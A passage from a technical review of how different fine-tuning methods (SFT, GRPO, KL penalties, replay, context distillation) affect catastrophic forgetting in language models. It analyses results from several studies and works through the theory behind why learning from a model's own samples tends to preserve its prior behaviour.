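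But the wrong answers may also protect prior behavior. At the start of training, the upward push on g and the downward push on b are equally strong, so they cancel on any text the two answers share before the first edit, and the updates concentrate on the part that changes. SPoT therefore differs from plain SFT in its learning rate, its use of wrong answers, and its reference model, and any of the three could explain the retention.

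Lin and Han also ran SPoT on 2,000 of Gemini's own answers instead of the corrections. IFEval accuracy was 82.6%, 0.4 points below the start, while plain SFT on Gemini's answers scored 79.6%. Math accuracy fell in both cases, to 44.1% with SPoT and 41.0% with SFT. Switching plain SFT from Gemini's answers to the much more familiar corrections raised IFEval accuracy by only 0.4 points. So the training method seems to have mattered more for retention than how familiar the answers were, although the SPoT run used half as much data.

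GRPO also caused some forgetting here. It improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 14.3 points, compared with 6.0 for SPoT, but it lowered the model's IFEval score by 1.8 points and its Connect4 score by 3.2.

### A KL penalty on the new answers

Other researchers have added the penalty to SFT directly, using the loss

L = L_SFT + β · KL(π‖π₀)

When a model is trained on fixed answers, the penalty usually compares its next-token probabilities with the reference model's at each position in the given answer. Unlike in GRPO, the penalty is therefore computed on text the model didn't write.

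Two studies tried the same three values of β and got very different results. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with LoRA on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They measured the gain as the rise in a score for similarity to the given answer and averaged seven runs per setting. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B on long reasoning traces about company finances or science. Both studies measured the drop in points on general benchmarks, but they used different benchmarks.

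| β | Writing tasks: drop | Writing tasks: gain | Finance: drop | Finance: accuracy (%) | Science: drop | Science: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 73.4 | not run | not run |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 54.8 | 73.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 71.3 | 17.9 | 79.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 13.7 | 75.9 |

In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, the weakest penalty nearly halved the drop without reducing learning. Setting β = 0.01 almost eliminated the drop but reduced the gain from training by about a quarter. This is good evidence that a penalty can protect SFT on fixed answers from forgetting, even when it is applied only to the new task.

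Chavan and colleagues conclude that the penalty offers no reliable benefit. That is clearly right for finance, where the model forgot more as the penalty grew. With β = 0.1, it scored 0% on HumanEval, a coding test, and its finance score fell below the 70.5% it had before training. A penalty that favors the original model should not push the model this far from it, so the optimization may have gone wrong. The learning rate was 5e-5, ten times what Lin and Han used for SFT on the same model, and Chavan and colleagues did not vary it in the penalty experiment.

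The science result is less clear because that experiment has no run without the penalty. In the paper's main experiments, the model scored 36.6% on HumanEval and 46.2% on IFEval after plain SFT on science. With the penalty, it scored 50.6% to 77.4% on HumanEval and 51.9% to 55.1% on IFEval. The original model's score on each test was nearly the same in the two experiments, so if the other training settings matched, the penalty helped.

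Such a penalty can be hard to tune. Suppose the original model gives the next token of the given answer a probability of 10%. The SFT loss pushes this toward 100%, and the penalty pulls it back toward 10%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the combined loss is lowest at 99.96% when β is 0.1, so the penalty allows almost the whole change. When β is 1, the loss is lowest at about 48%, which prevents the model from fully learning the answer.

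By this calculation, the penalties that Riemer and colleagues used should have had very little effect. Their models may have stopped far from the minimum, since 1,000 examples in batches of 8 make only 125 updates per pass. The same β also gives a penalty of different strength if one study sums the KL over a whole answer and another averages it over tokens.

Chavan and colleagues got much better retention by restricting the weight updates instead. Their method, Subspace Tuning, ranks the directions in each weight matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them and blocks updates along the top 99%. After training on finance, the model reached 73.0% on the new task and averaged 82.3% on the old benchmarks, up from 81.0% before training, so forgetting was not inevitable even with these fixed answers.

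### Using the original model as a teacher

A penalty has also done little to prevent forgetting when models are trained on plain documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained chat models on invented news stories and biomedical texts. Instruction following, mathematics and coding declined about as much with a KL penalty as with ordinary fine-tuning.

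An alternative, DiSC, uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The teacher reads the beginning of a document and assigns probabilities to each token of the next sentence. The model in training sees that sentence without the beginning and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so it has to absorb the information in the beginning. Like SDFT, DiSC trains the model to match a copy of itself that has more information, but DiSC uses the document's own sentences and needs no sampling.

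Ordinary fine-tuning on documents lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and more than 25 in mathematics. With DiSC, both losses stayed below 5 points and the model learned more about the documents. DiSC trains only on off-policy text, so this is another case of low forgetting without the model's own samples. It also avoids the conflict in the calculation above, because a single target combines the new information with the original model's behavior.

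### A penalty on text from outside the task

Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) measured drift on general text instead of on the new answers. This is a form of replay, which normally requires stored old material, but a language model can generate its own. Given only the start-of-text marker, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

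The researchers added KL(π₀‖π) on this replay text to the SFT loss. With y sampled from the original model, the penalty is

KL(π₀‖π) = E[log π₀(y)] − E[log π(y)]

Training cannot change the first term, so reducing the penalty amounts to SFT on text that the original model wrote. Ordinary SFT on the replay text has the same average gradient as the penalty, but it is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only correct answer, whereas the penalty compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

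Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Plain SFT lowered the scores, but the KL penalty on text the model had generated itself almost completely prevented this. The penalty worked equally well on text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary SFT on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn that text's style.

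The choice of text on which the penalty is computed could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A penalty on the new answers opposes the SFT loss on the tokens the model is supposed to learn, and it constrains the model's behavior on old prompts only indirectly. A penalty on general text lets the model change its answers to the new task while limiting changes elsewhere. The writing tasks of Riemer and colleagues involve varied everyday English, so a penalty on them may protect more of the model's general behavior than one on financial calculations.

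Comparing the studies cannot establish this, because they also differ in learning rate, model size, use of LoRA and KL direction. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*. They trained OLMo-1B on math problems mixed with an equal amount of one kind of extra text, keeping the number of updates the same. The table shows average accuracy on older tests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

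| Extra text | Older tests (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| None | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| The original model's answers to the new prompts | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| The original model's text from an empty prompt | 27.38 | 26.00 |
| A sample of the pretraining data | 24.73 | 15.09 |

Text generated from an empty prompt protected the older abilities better than answers to the new prompts did, and it interfered less with learning. With half as much of this text, the model did even better, scoring 28.24% on the older tests and 29.34% on GSM8K. The comparison probably exaggerates the conflict on the new prompts, because the original model could solve almost none of the problems, so its answers taught mistakes.

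A second experiment used a model that was better at the new task. Bansal and Sanghavi trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on medical questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 45.0% to 35.8% after plain SFT. When the training data also included the model's own answers to the medical prompts, accuracy was 40.0%, and when it instead included text the model generated from an empty prompt, accuracy was 51.7%. However, AIME has only 30 problems, and on graduate-level science questions, where SFT lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, neither kind of text recovered more than one point.

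Self-generated replay has not always helped much, and Riemer and colleagues found the text it produced too uniform. Ordinary web text worked better for them. Adding one web example per training example cut the average drop from 15.4 to 5.4 points with almost no loss of learning. Combining this with the weakest KL penalty on the new answers cut the drop to 2.8 points.

Replay also needs a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models mainly on English and then taught them Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish with the penalty and keep its English. A model with 6 million weights, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, had to get worse at one language to improve at the other. Most of their models were this small, and their one test on a chat model covered only multiple-choice questions. Text generated from an empty prompt resembles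 web pages more than conversations, so it may do less to preserve a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

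## Why would learning from its own samples keep a model near its start?

A model that learns from its own samples can only change the probabilities of answers it already gives, while training on written answers can move it toward any answer. Shenfeld and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Under its conditions, reinforcement learning finds the policy closest to the starting model among all those that solve a new task perfectly, even without a KL penalty. (A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers.) Ordinary training doesn't meet these conditions, and in a case simple enough to calculate, the conclusion holds only approximately. Several 2026 papers give other explanations, each of which also relies on strong assumptions.

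### The closest policy that is always correct

Take a prompt with two correct answers. The model gives answer A a probability of 0.3, answer B 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. If it writes many answers and a filter discards the wrong ones, 75% of the remaining answers are A and 25% are B. Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma states that no other always-correct distribution has a smaller KL(new‖old). The proof rests on one identity, which holds for any always-correct distribution q:

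KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_filtered) + ln(1/p(correct))

Here p is the model, p_filtered is the model with its wrong answers removed, and p(correct) is 0.4. The last term is the same for every q, about 0.92 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The other term is zero only if q is p_filtered. Demonstrations of B alone give a total of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Of that, 0.92 is the minimum for a model that is always correct, and the other 1.39 comes from giving up A, which was also correct.

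The 3-to-1 mix is also the best one for KL(old‖new), the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues use to predict forgetting, at any fixed success rate below 100%. (At 100% that divergence is infinite.)

The lemma applies to reinforcement learning because the average REINFORCE update with a 0/1 reward equals the SFT gradient on the filtered distribution, multiplied by the success rate. Each update therefore points toward the nearest always-correct distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the whole training run as two alternating operations:

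1. Filter the current model's answers, which gives the always-correct distribution qₜ closest to the current policy πₜ.
2. Fit the model to that distribution, which gives the policy πₜ₊₁ with the smallest KL(qₜ‖π) among those the model can represent.

According to the theorem, this procedure converges to the perfect policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among those the model can represent.

### What ordinary gradient steps do

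The paper's appendix lists the conditions. The representable policies must form an exponential family (roughly, distributions whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalization) with full support, and at least one of these policies must be perfect. Each fit in step 2 must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't form such a family, and that training may not converge exactly to the closest policy.

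Two of these conditions conflict if taken literally, because full support requires every policy to give every answer some probability, while a perfect policy gives wrong answers zero probability. The natural fix is to include policies that the family can approach but not reach.

The exact fit is a bigger problem, because reinforcement learning takes only a small step toward the filtered distribution before sampling again. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* gives the average policy gradient update for a model with one adjustable score (logit) per answer. The update to each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The table applies this formula to the example and compares the results with those for two other kinds of training data.

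| Training data | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in the wrong answers' logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, unfiltered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's own answers, reward 1 if correct | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Demonstrations of B | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.60 |

A model that raises the probability of whatever it samples doesn't change on average, because probabilities must sum to 1. This explains the row of zeros and is the most basic reason why training on fresh samples changes a model little. Only the reward gives the updates a direction. By contrast, training on demonstrations of B also lowers the probability of A, the correct answer the model gives most often.

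With the reward, however, A's logit rises three times as fast as B's, so the ratio between them grows. The next batch of samples contains a larger share of A, which also shifts the filtered target. The table below compares very small gradient steps with the closest policy that has the same success rate.

| Success rate | Gradient steps: A / B | KL(new‖old) | Closest policy: A / B | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
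| 90% | 80% / 10% | 0.61 | 67.5% / 22.5% | 0.55 |
| 99% | 95% / 4% | 1.02 | 74.3% / 24.8% | 0.86 |
| Limit of 100% | 100% / 0% | 1.20 | 75% / 25% | 0.92 |

Even the theorem's allowance for inexact fits doesn't help here, because the error at each step shrinks roughly as one over the number of steps taken, and these errors have no finite sum.

In this example, reinforcement learning ends up at the correct answer with the highest probability, not at the closest perfect policy. It stays much closer to the start than SFT on B does, but SFT on A would end in the same place. Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't find the closest perfect policy. When they calculated the closest perfect labeling and used it for SFT, the network kept more of its old accuracy than it did with reinforcement learning.

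A small KL penalty would change the limit, because the ideal penalized solution keeps the probabilities of correct answers in their original ratio. But the theorem was meant to explain retention without a penalty, and in that case the calculation conflicts with it.

### Why Self-SFT forgets anyway

With unlimited samples, Self-SFT would train toward the closest distribution in the lemma. If the model can represent that distribution, the theorem's procedure reaches it in one round. Under the theorem, Self-SFT and reinforcement learning should therefore reach the same endpoint, so the theorem can't explain why Chen and colleagues saw so much more forgetting with Self-SFT.

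Their models evidently did not end up near that target. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B's KL(start‖trained), estimated on 100 test questions, was 39.3 with Self-SFT and 4.1 with GRPO.

One likely reason is that five samples per prompt cover few of the correct wordings. In the A/B example, five answers include both A and B only 32% of the time. They include A but not B 51% of the time, and a model that fits those answers perfectly would no longer produce B. A model could still learn the right mix by averaging over thousands of similar prompts if it doesn't memorize the wording of each answer.

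But GRPO also used only five answers per prompt in each pass, so a small sample can't be the whole explanation. Reusing stored answers probably matters too. With fresh samples, the accidental pushes toward particular wordings average out to zero, as in the table's first row. A second pass over stored answers pushes the model toward the same wordings again.

The learning rate may matter for the same reason. Chen and colleagues list one rate per model, with no separate rate for GRPO, so GRPO apparently also ran at 1e-4 on the small models and forgot little. If so, the high rate did harm mainly when combined with stored answers, perhaps because it let the model memorize them within two passes. One could test this by giving Self-SFT 5, 50 and 500 samples per prompt while keeping the number of updates and the learning rate the same. If the lemma explains the forgetting, it should fall steadily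 as the samples cover more of the filtered distribution.

### When the reward pays for giving something up

The lemma compares only policies that earn the full reward. If earning it requires dropping a behavior, the closest of those policies drops it too. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 95% of the time and is then trained with a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. A policy that still refuses some of these requests can't earn the full reward, so the closest policy that does earn it never refuses. Its divergence from the original model, KL(new‖old), is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

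A model changes more slowly when it learns from its own samples. If it complies with probability p, the average gradient on the log-odds of complying is p(1 − p) in reinforcement learning and 1 − p in SFT on compliant answers. The SFT gradient is 20 times as large at 5% compliance and twice as large at 50%, and the two are nearly equal at 90%. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* derives the same factor of p for its classifier. A short reinforcement learning run might therefore leave most refusals in place, but a long one would not.

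The lemma, like the KL penalty, covers only the new task's prompts, but Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting depends on the distance measured on old tasks' prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for why larger shifts on the new task disrupt prior knowledge.

### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues approach the question through the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose that π* is the ideal policy and SFT trains on answers sampled from it. The SFT loss is then KL(π*‖π) plus a constant, so SFT penalizes the model heavily for giving a low probability to anything that π* produces. The reinforcement learning objective can be written as

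J_RL = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z

where π* is the ideal solution to the penalized objective and Z is its normalizing constant. As in the earlier example of prose and equations, this direction of KL can stay modest while a behavior disappears. On the usual view, SFT should therefore cover old and new behavior alike, and reinforcement learning should abandon the old for the new.

To find out why the opposite happens in language models, Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with bell curves on a line. The ideal policy has an old peak at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, with 25%. They measured retention by the overlap between the model's curve and the old peak, and learning by its overlap with the new peak. They stopped training when the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

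In one simulation, the model was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. It could reach the new peak only by stretching or moving. Overlap with the old peak dropped by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with reinforcement learning, so SFT forgot slightly less, as the usual view predicts.

In the other case, the model started with two peaks, one near the old peak and one at 0.5, well short of the new one. SFT reached the new peak by moving probability out of the old one, and the old overlap dropped by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak to the target and left the old one largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like this second case because they already have many distinct behaviors.

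Reinforcement learning also began to forget the old peak when the second peak had to travel a distance of 4 to 6, rather than 3. This fits the idea that sampling protects prior behavior only if the new behavior is within reach.

The two-peak result also depends on the learning rate. The SFT run that forgot used a rate of 0.15, fifteen times the rate for reinforcement learning. At the same rate of 0.01, SFT failed to learn the new peak, and the simulation can't show whether more steps would have been enough, or how much SFT would have forgotten during them. The drop of 0.12, which Chen and colleagues call severe, is much smaller than either drop in the one-peak case.

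This account also does not fully explain the language model experiments. The formula for π* divides the reward by β, so it is undefined when β is zero. Yet Chen and colleagues set β to zero in an ablation and usually found about the same low forgetting. As β shrinks toward zero, π* approaches the lemma's filtered distribution, but the term that holds the model to π* also shrinks.

The language model experiments also used different targets for the two methods. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas the reinforcement learning target, π*, is a reweighted version of the starting model. The difference in forgetting could therefore come from the targets rather than the direction of the divergence.

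### A target that already includes the old behavior

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* replaces the simulations with exact results, and these make the role of the target clearer. The model is a mixture of an old and a new behavior, with a share w on the old one. Even if the model already represents both behaviors perfectly and has only w left to learn, SFT on new data drives w to zero. If the two behaviors never produce the same output, the SFT loss is

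ln(1/(1 − w)) + a constant

The first term falls from 1.39 when the old behavior has a 75% share to 0.69 at 50% and 0 when it is gone. Nothing in the new data rewards the model for keeping the old behavior. This result holds for any two different distributions, not just bell curves.

For reinforcement learning, the paper minimizes KL(model‖target), where the target gives the old behavior a share α. The best solution is w = α, so the old behavior survives. The paper also bounds how strongly training on the new behavior disturbs the old one. That disturbance depends on the probability of mistaking an old output for a new one, which is at most

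½ · √((1 − w)/w) · exp(−δ²/8)

where δ is the distance between the two centers in standard deviations. With equal shares, the limit is about 0.30 when δ is 2 and 0.006 when δ is 6. The bound assumes bell curves of the same shape, separate parameters for each behavior, an old component that is already correct, and exact averages instead of samples.

But keeping the old behavior is as much an assumption here as a result, because the target explicitly includes it. SFT would keep it equally well with such a target. The paper proves that if a fraction λ of the SFT data comes from the old behavior, the best solution keeps exactly that share. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* similarly notes that the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives.

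The usual reinforcement learning objective doesn't automatically supply a target of this kind. Suppose the old behavior starts with a 75% share and earns no reward, while the new behavior earns 1. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy leaves the old behavior a share of about six billionths. With β = 1, it leaves 52%. To keep its share under a weak penalty, the old behavior would have to earn the reward too.

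Sampling can also cause forgetting that doesn't show up in the exact averages. If the old behavior's share has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no example of it. The update is then much like one on new data alone. Drawing 10% of each batch from old data reduces that chance to less than 0.1%, and reweighting the samples keeps the average update unchanged.

### Style that earns no reward

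The mixture models have no prompts, so they can't show how training on one prompt affects answers to another. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* examines this in a classifier with two classes of answer and several interchangeable wordings for each. The reward depends only on the class. An SFT teacher always picks the right class but may prefer certain wordings, as a person might always write "four" and never "4".

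At the same weights and on the same prompt, SFT and reinforcement learning adjust the classes in the same direction, but they affect the wordings differently. If the model starts with no preference among wordings, reinforcement learning with exact policy gradients never creates one, because every correct wording has the same probability and the same reward. SFT trains the model to share the teacher's preference and ties that preference to whatever the new task's prompts have in common.

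This can cause wrong answers because the classifier outputs the single wording with the highest score. If the teacher always uses the same wording for one class but varies it for the other, SFT raises the score of the fixed wording on prompts that resemble the new task. That wording can then score higher than every wording of the correct class on some of these prompts, including old ones that the model used to classify correctly.

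The paper proves that SFT causes some errors on the old task in this way, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof assumes that both methods start from a model that is perfect on the old task and has no preference among wordings, that the new prompts have a nonzero average, and that the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other. It covers only a limited training time. With small enough steps, the errors from SFT eventually disappear if training continues.

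In simulations of eight tasks learned in sequence, reinforcement learning forgot nothing when averages were nearly exact, while SFT forgot some at every learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.5. This gap disappeared when the researchers removed the teacher's preferences, which is good evidence for the mechanism within the model. With only 25 training prompts per task, reinforcement learning also forgot, but less than SFT at each learning rate.

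The least realistic assumption is that the model has no initial preference. Every language model gives some wordings a higher probability than others, and policy gradients then strengthen the most likely one, as in the A/B example. Although the reward does not depend on style, the updates amplify the model's existing style. This may still do less damage than teaching it someone else's.

### Keeping every valid strategy

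Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to reasoning. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or trial and error, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning amplifies every strategy that works on the training prompts, while SFT amplifies only those the teacher demonstrated.

The choice of strategy on one prompt affects another prompt to the extent that the model represents the two as similar. Say that the model approaches an old problem with algebra 50% of the time, trial and error 30% and estimation 20%. It then trains on one similar problem for which algebra and trial and error both work, and the SFT teacher demonstrates algebra. In the theory's limit, the model's choices on the old problem become:

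| | Algebra | Trial and error | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| After SFT on algebra | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If only trial and error solves the old problem, reinforcement learning makes success on it more likely, while SFT makes success impossible. Both methods forget the old problem if only estimation solves it. Reinforcement learning therefore causes forgetting when the new task favors strategies that don't work on the old one.

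With several training prompts, reinforcement learning can lose some valid strategies. On an old prompt, only the strategies with the most total support from similar training prompts survive in the limit. For example, if algebra works on two training problems that are equally similar to the old one, and trial and error works on only one of them, trial and error disappears.

The theory assumes fixed representations of the prompts, very small training steps, and training prompts whose representations don't overlap, though the results extend to overlapping representations that are linearly independent. It also assumes a tiny but nonzero KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues point out that without any penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. This matches the calculation for A and B.

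They found a narrowing of this kind after training Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. They compared 16 answers per question before and after training, on 240 questions from six benchmarks. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The model may have lost invalid strategies, collapsed toward the most likely valid ones, or both.

About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Training did not necessarily create these strategies, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

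The same experiments also confirm that models can forget during reinforcement learning. After training on the same mathematics problems, the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma-3-12B moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered Gemma's scores on all of those tasks, while the smaller Qwen model improved on some of them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a closer match between the Qwen student and its Qwen teacher, which fits their theory. But they used a learning rate of 5e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for reinforcement learning, so the larger losses after SFT may be due as much to this fiftyfold difference as to the choice of strategies.

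## Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

In a small image classifier, the distance between the trained network and its starting point predicts forgetting almost perfectly. In language models, distance separates reinforcement learning from SFT but is much worse at ranking runs of similar methods. The strongest claim for it comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who propose an "empirical forgetting law". Whatever the algorithm or settings, they argue, the amount of forgetting follows from

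KL(start‖trained), averaged over the new task's prompts

Surprisingly, the KL is measured on the new task's prompts rather than the old ones. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that on an old task's own prompts, KL and forgetting are linked almost by definition. Suppose the starting model's distribution p over answers to an old prompt matches the true one, and training changes it to q. The average loss on that prompt rises from −Σ p log p to −Σ p log q, a difference of exactly KL(p‖q). For accuracy, there are only upper bounds on forgetting, such as Luo and colleagues' bound and a similar one in *TMS* (2026). But a language model has too many old tasks to measure them all. Drift on the new prompts is easy to measure, even during training, but nothing guarantees that it tracks what happens on other prompts.

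### One image, five correct labels

Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the law on ParityMNIST, the digit-labeling task in which any label of the right parity is correct. Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, but on ParityMNIST they could collect about 500 results per method, including checkpoints from mid-training. They varied the learning rate from 3e-6 to 1e-3 and measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothing images.

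They compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, with three kinds of SFT that differed only in their labels. The first used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. The second picked labels at random, using 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The third used "oracle" labels, drawn from the distribution closest to the starting network's own among those that always give a correct label.

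These labels are equally correct but imply very different amounts of drift. The network's first round of training used random labels of the right parity, so for an even digit it should start by giving each of the five even labels a probability of about 20%. The table shows KL(start‖trained) for an even digit once the network gives the intended labels a total probability of 99%.

| Labels for even digits | KL(start‖trained) |
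|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3.19 |
| 0 or 4 | 2.09 |
| Oracle (all five equally) | 0 |

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against measured KL, the results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two arbitrary labelings gave different trade-offs between new accuracy and old accuracy, but their curves of forgetting against KL coincided.

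They also tested other measures of change on the same task.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
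| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Longer or faster training should increase both KL and the size of the weight change. If KL predicted forgetting only because it reflects the amount of training, the size of the weight change should have predicted it nearly as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out another proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less, that its updates are sparse. Their updates looked sparse only because they stored the weights in bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that rounding erases small changes. When they used 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed the same.

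The paper says that no other measure predicted forgetting nearly as well as KL(start‖trained), but KL(trained‖start) came close. This matters because the paper's theorem about reinforcement learning concerns KL(trained‖start), while its law uses KL(start‖trained). On ParityMNIST, the two directions predict forgetting almost equally well. They can differ in other settings, as in the earlier example of prose and equations.

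For the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so a zero average can't show that noise is the only problem. The paper also has no table comparing KL with other predictors for language models, so the evidence that KL predicts forgetting better than the alternatives comes from the small network.

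### Eighteen language model runs

Chen and colleagues measured the same quantity for their two smallest models and found that its correlation with the drop was only 0.52, which gives a straight-line fit an R² of 0.27. Each cell in the table gives KL(start‖trained), followed by the drop in points.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
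| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The relationship is weak partly because the data mix tasks. KLs are many times larger on Countdown than on the other two tasks, perhaps because its answers are longer and the estimates sum the drift over every token. Llama had forgotten nothing after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 70.6, but showed a drop of 28.9 after SFT on MMLU, with a KL of only 48.4. So a given KL doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting, even for one model.

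Within a single task, the correlation is much higher, at 0.75 on IFEval and 0.90 on both MMLU and Countdown, so Shenfeld and colleagues' law may hold for each task separately. But each correlation comes from only six runs, and much of it is due to GRPO, which has the smallest KL and the smallest drop every time. Without the two GRPO runs, the Countdown correlation falls from 0.90 to −0.18. The MMLU correlation is still 0.91, but only because Llama had larger KLs and larger drops than Qwen. Within each model, the SFT method with the larger KL caused less forgetting.

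In four of the six pairs of SFT and Self-SFT runs, the run with the larger KL had the smaller drop. The two Countdown pairs among these are weak evidence, because Llama's drops differ by only 1.1 points and Qwen's KLs by only 6%, and Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples. The MMLU pairs are stronger evidence, particularly Qwen's, where the KL was three times as large after SFT as after Self-SFT but the drop was two points smaller. However, these are single runs, and a two-point difference could be noise.

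Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the law on larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but only with supervised methods. They trained the models on invented news stories or biomedical documents, then calculated the correlation between KL divergence on the new material and forgetting on two tests.

| Model | Training documents | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
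| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none is. All four correlations are positive for the news stories, which caused more forgetting. The biomedical documents often caused little forgetting, so there was less for KL to predict. These results can't refute the law, but a relationship with an R² of 0.96 would normally show up even in six runs.

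The same study found that a different measure predicted forgetting well. The more post-training had improved a skill, the more fine-tuning tended to damage it. Before post-training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.4% on difficult mathematics problems. Post-training raised this to 49.9%, and fine-tuning on the news stories lowered it to 24.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, post-training had added only four points and fine-tuning removed less than two. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was 0.83 for this model, and between 0.56 and 0.98 for the other three. A single KL value for the whole model does not show which abilities will suffer.

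KL on new prompts therefore seems good enough to tell a typical SFT run from a typical GRPO run, but not to choose between two methods with similar KL. Some researchers already rely on it more heavily. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a method between SFT and reinforcement learning, uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, though it also reports scores on older benchmarks.

### Studies that measure a different distance

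Several other results from 2026 appear to contradict the law but measure something else. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with reinforcement learning and with SFT. They report that the reinforcement learning model forgot less, despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. They propose that retention depends on circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a task.

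Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. A learned mask over the model's 576 heads selects a circuit, the heads that matter when a detail of a chemistry question changes, such as the molecule or the order of the answers. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The reinforcement learning model's circuit contained about 68% of those heads, and the SFT model's contained about 52%.

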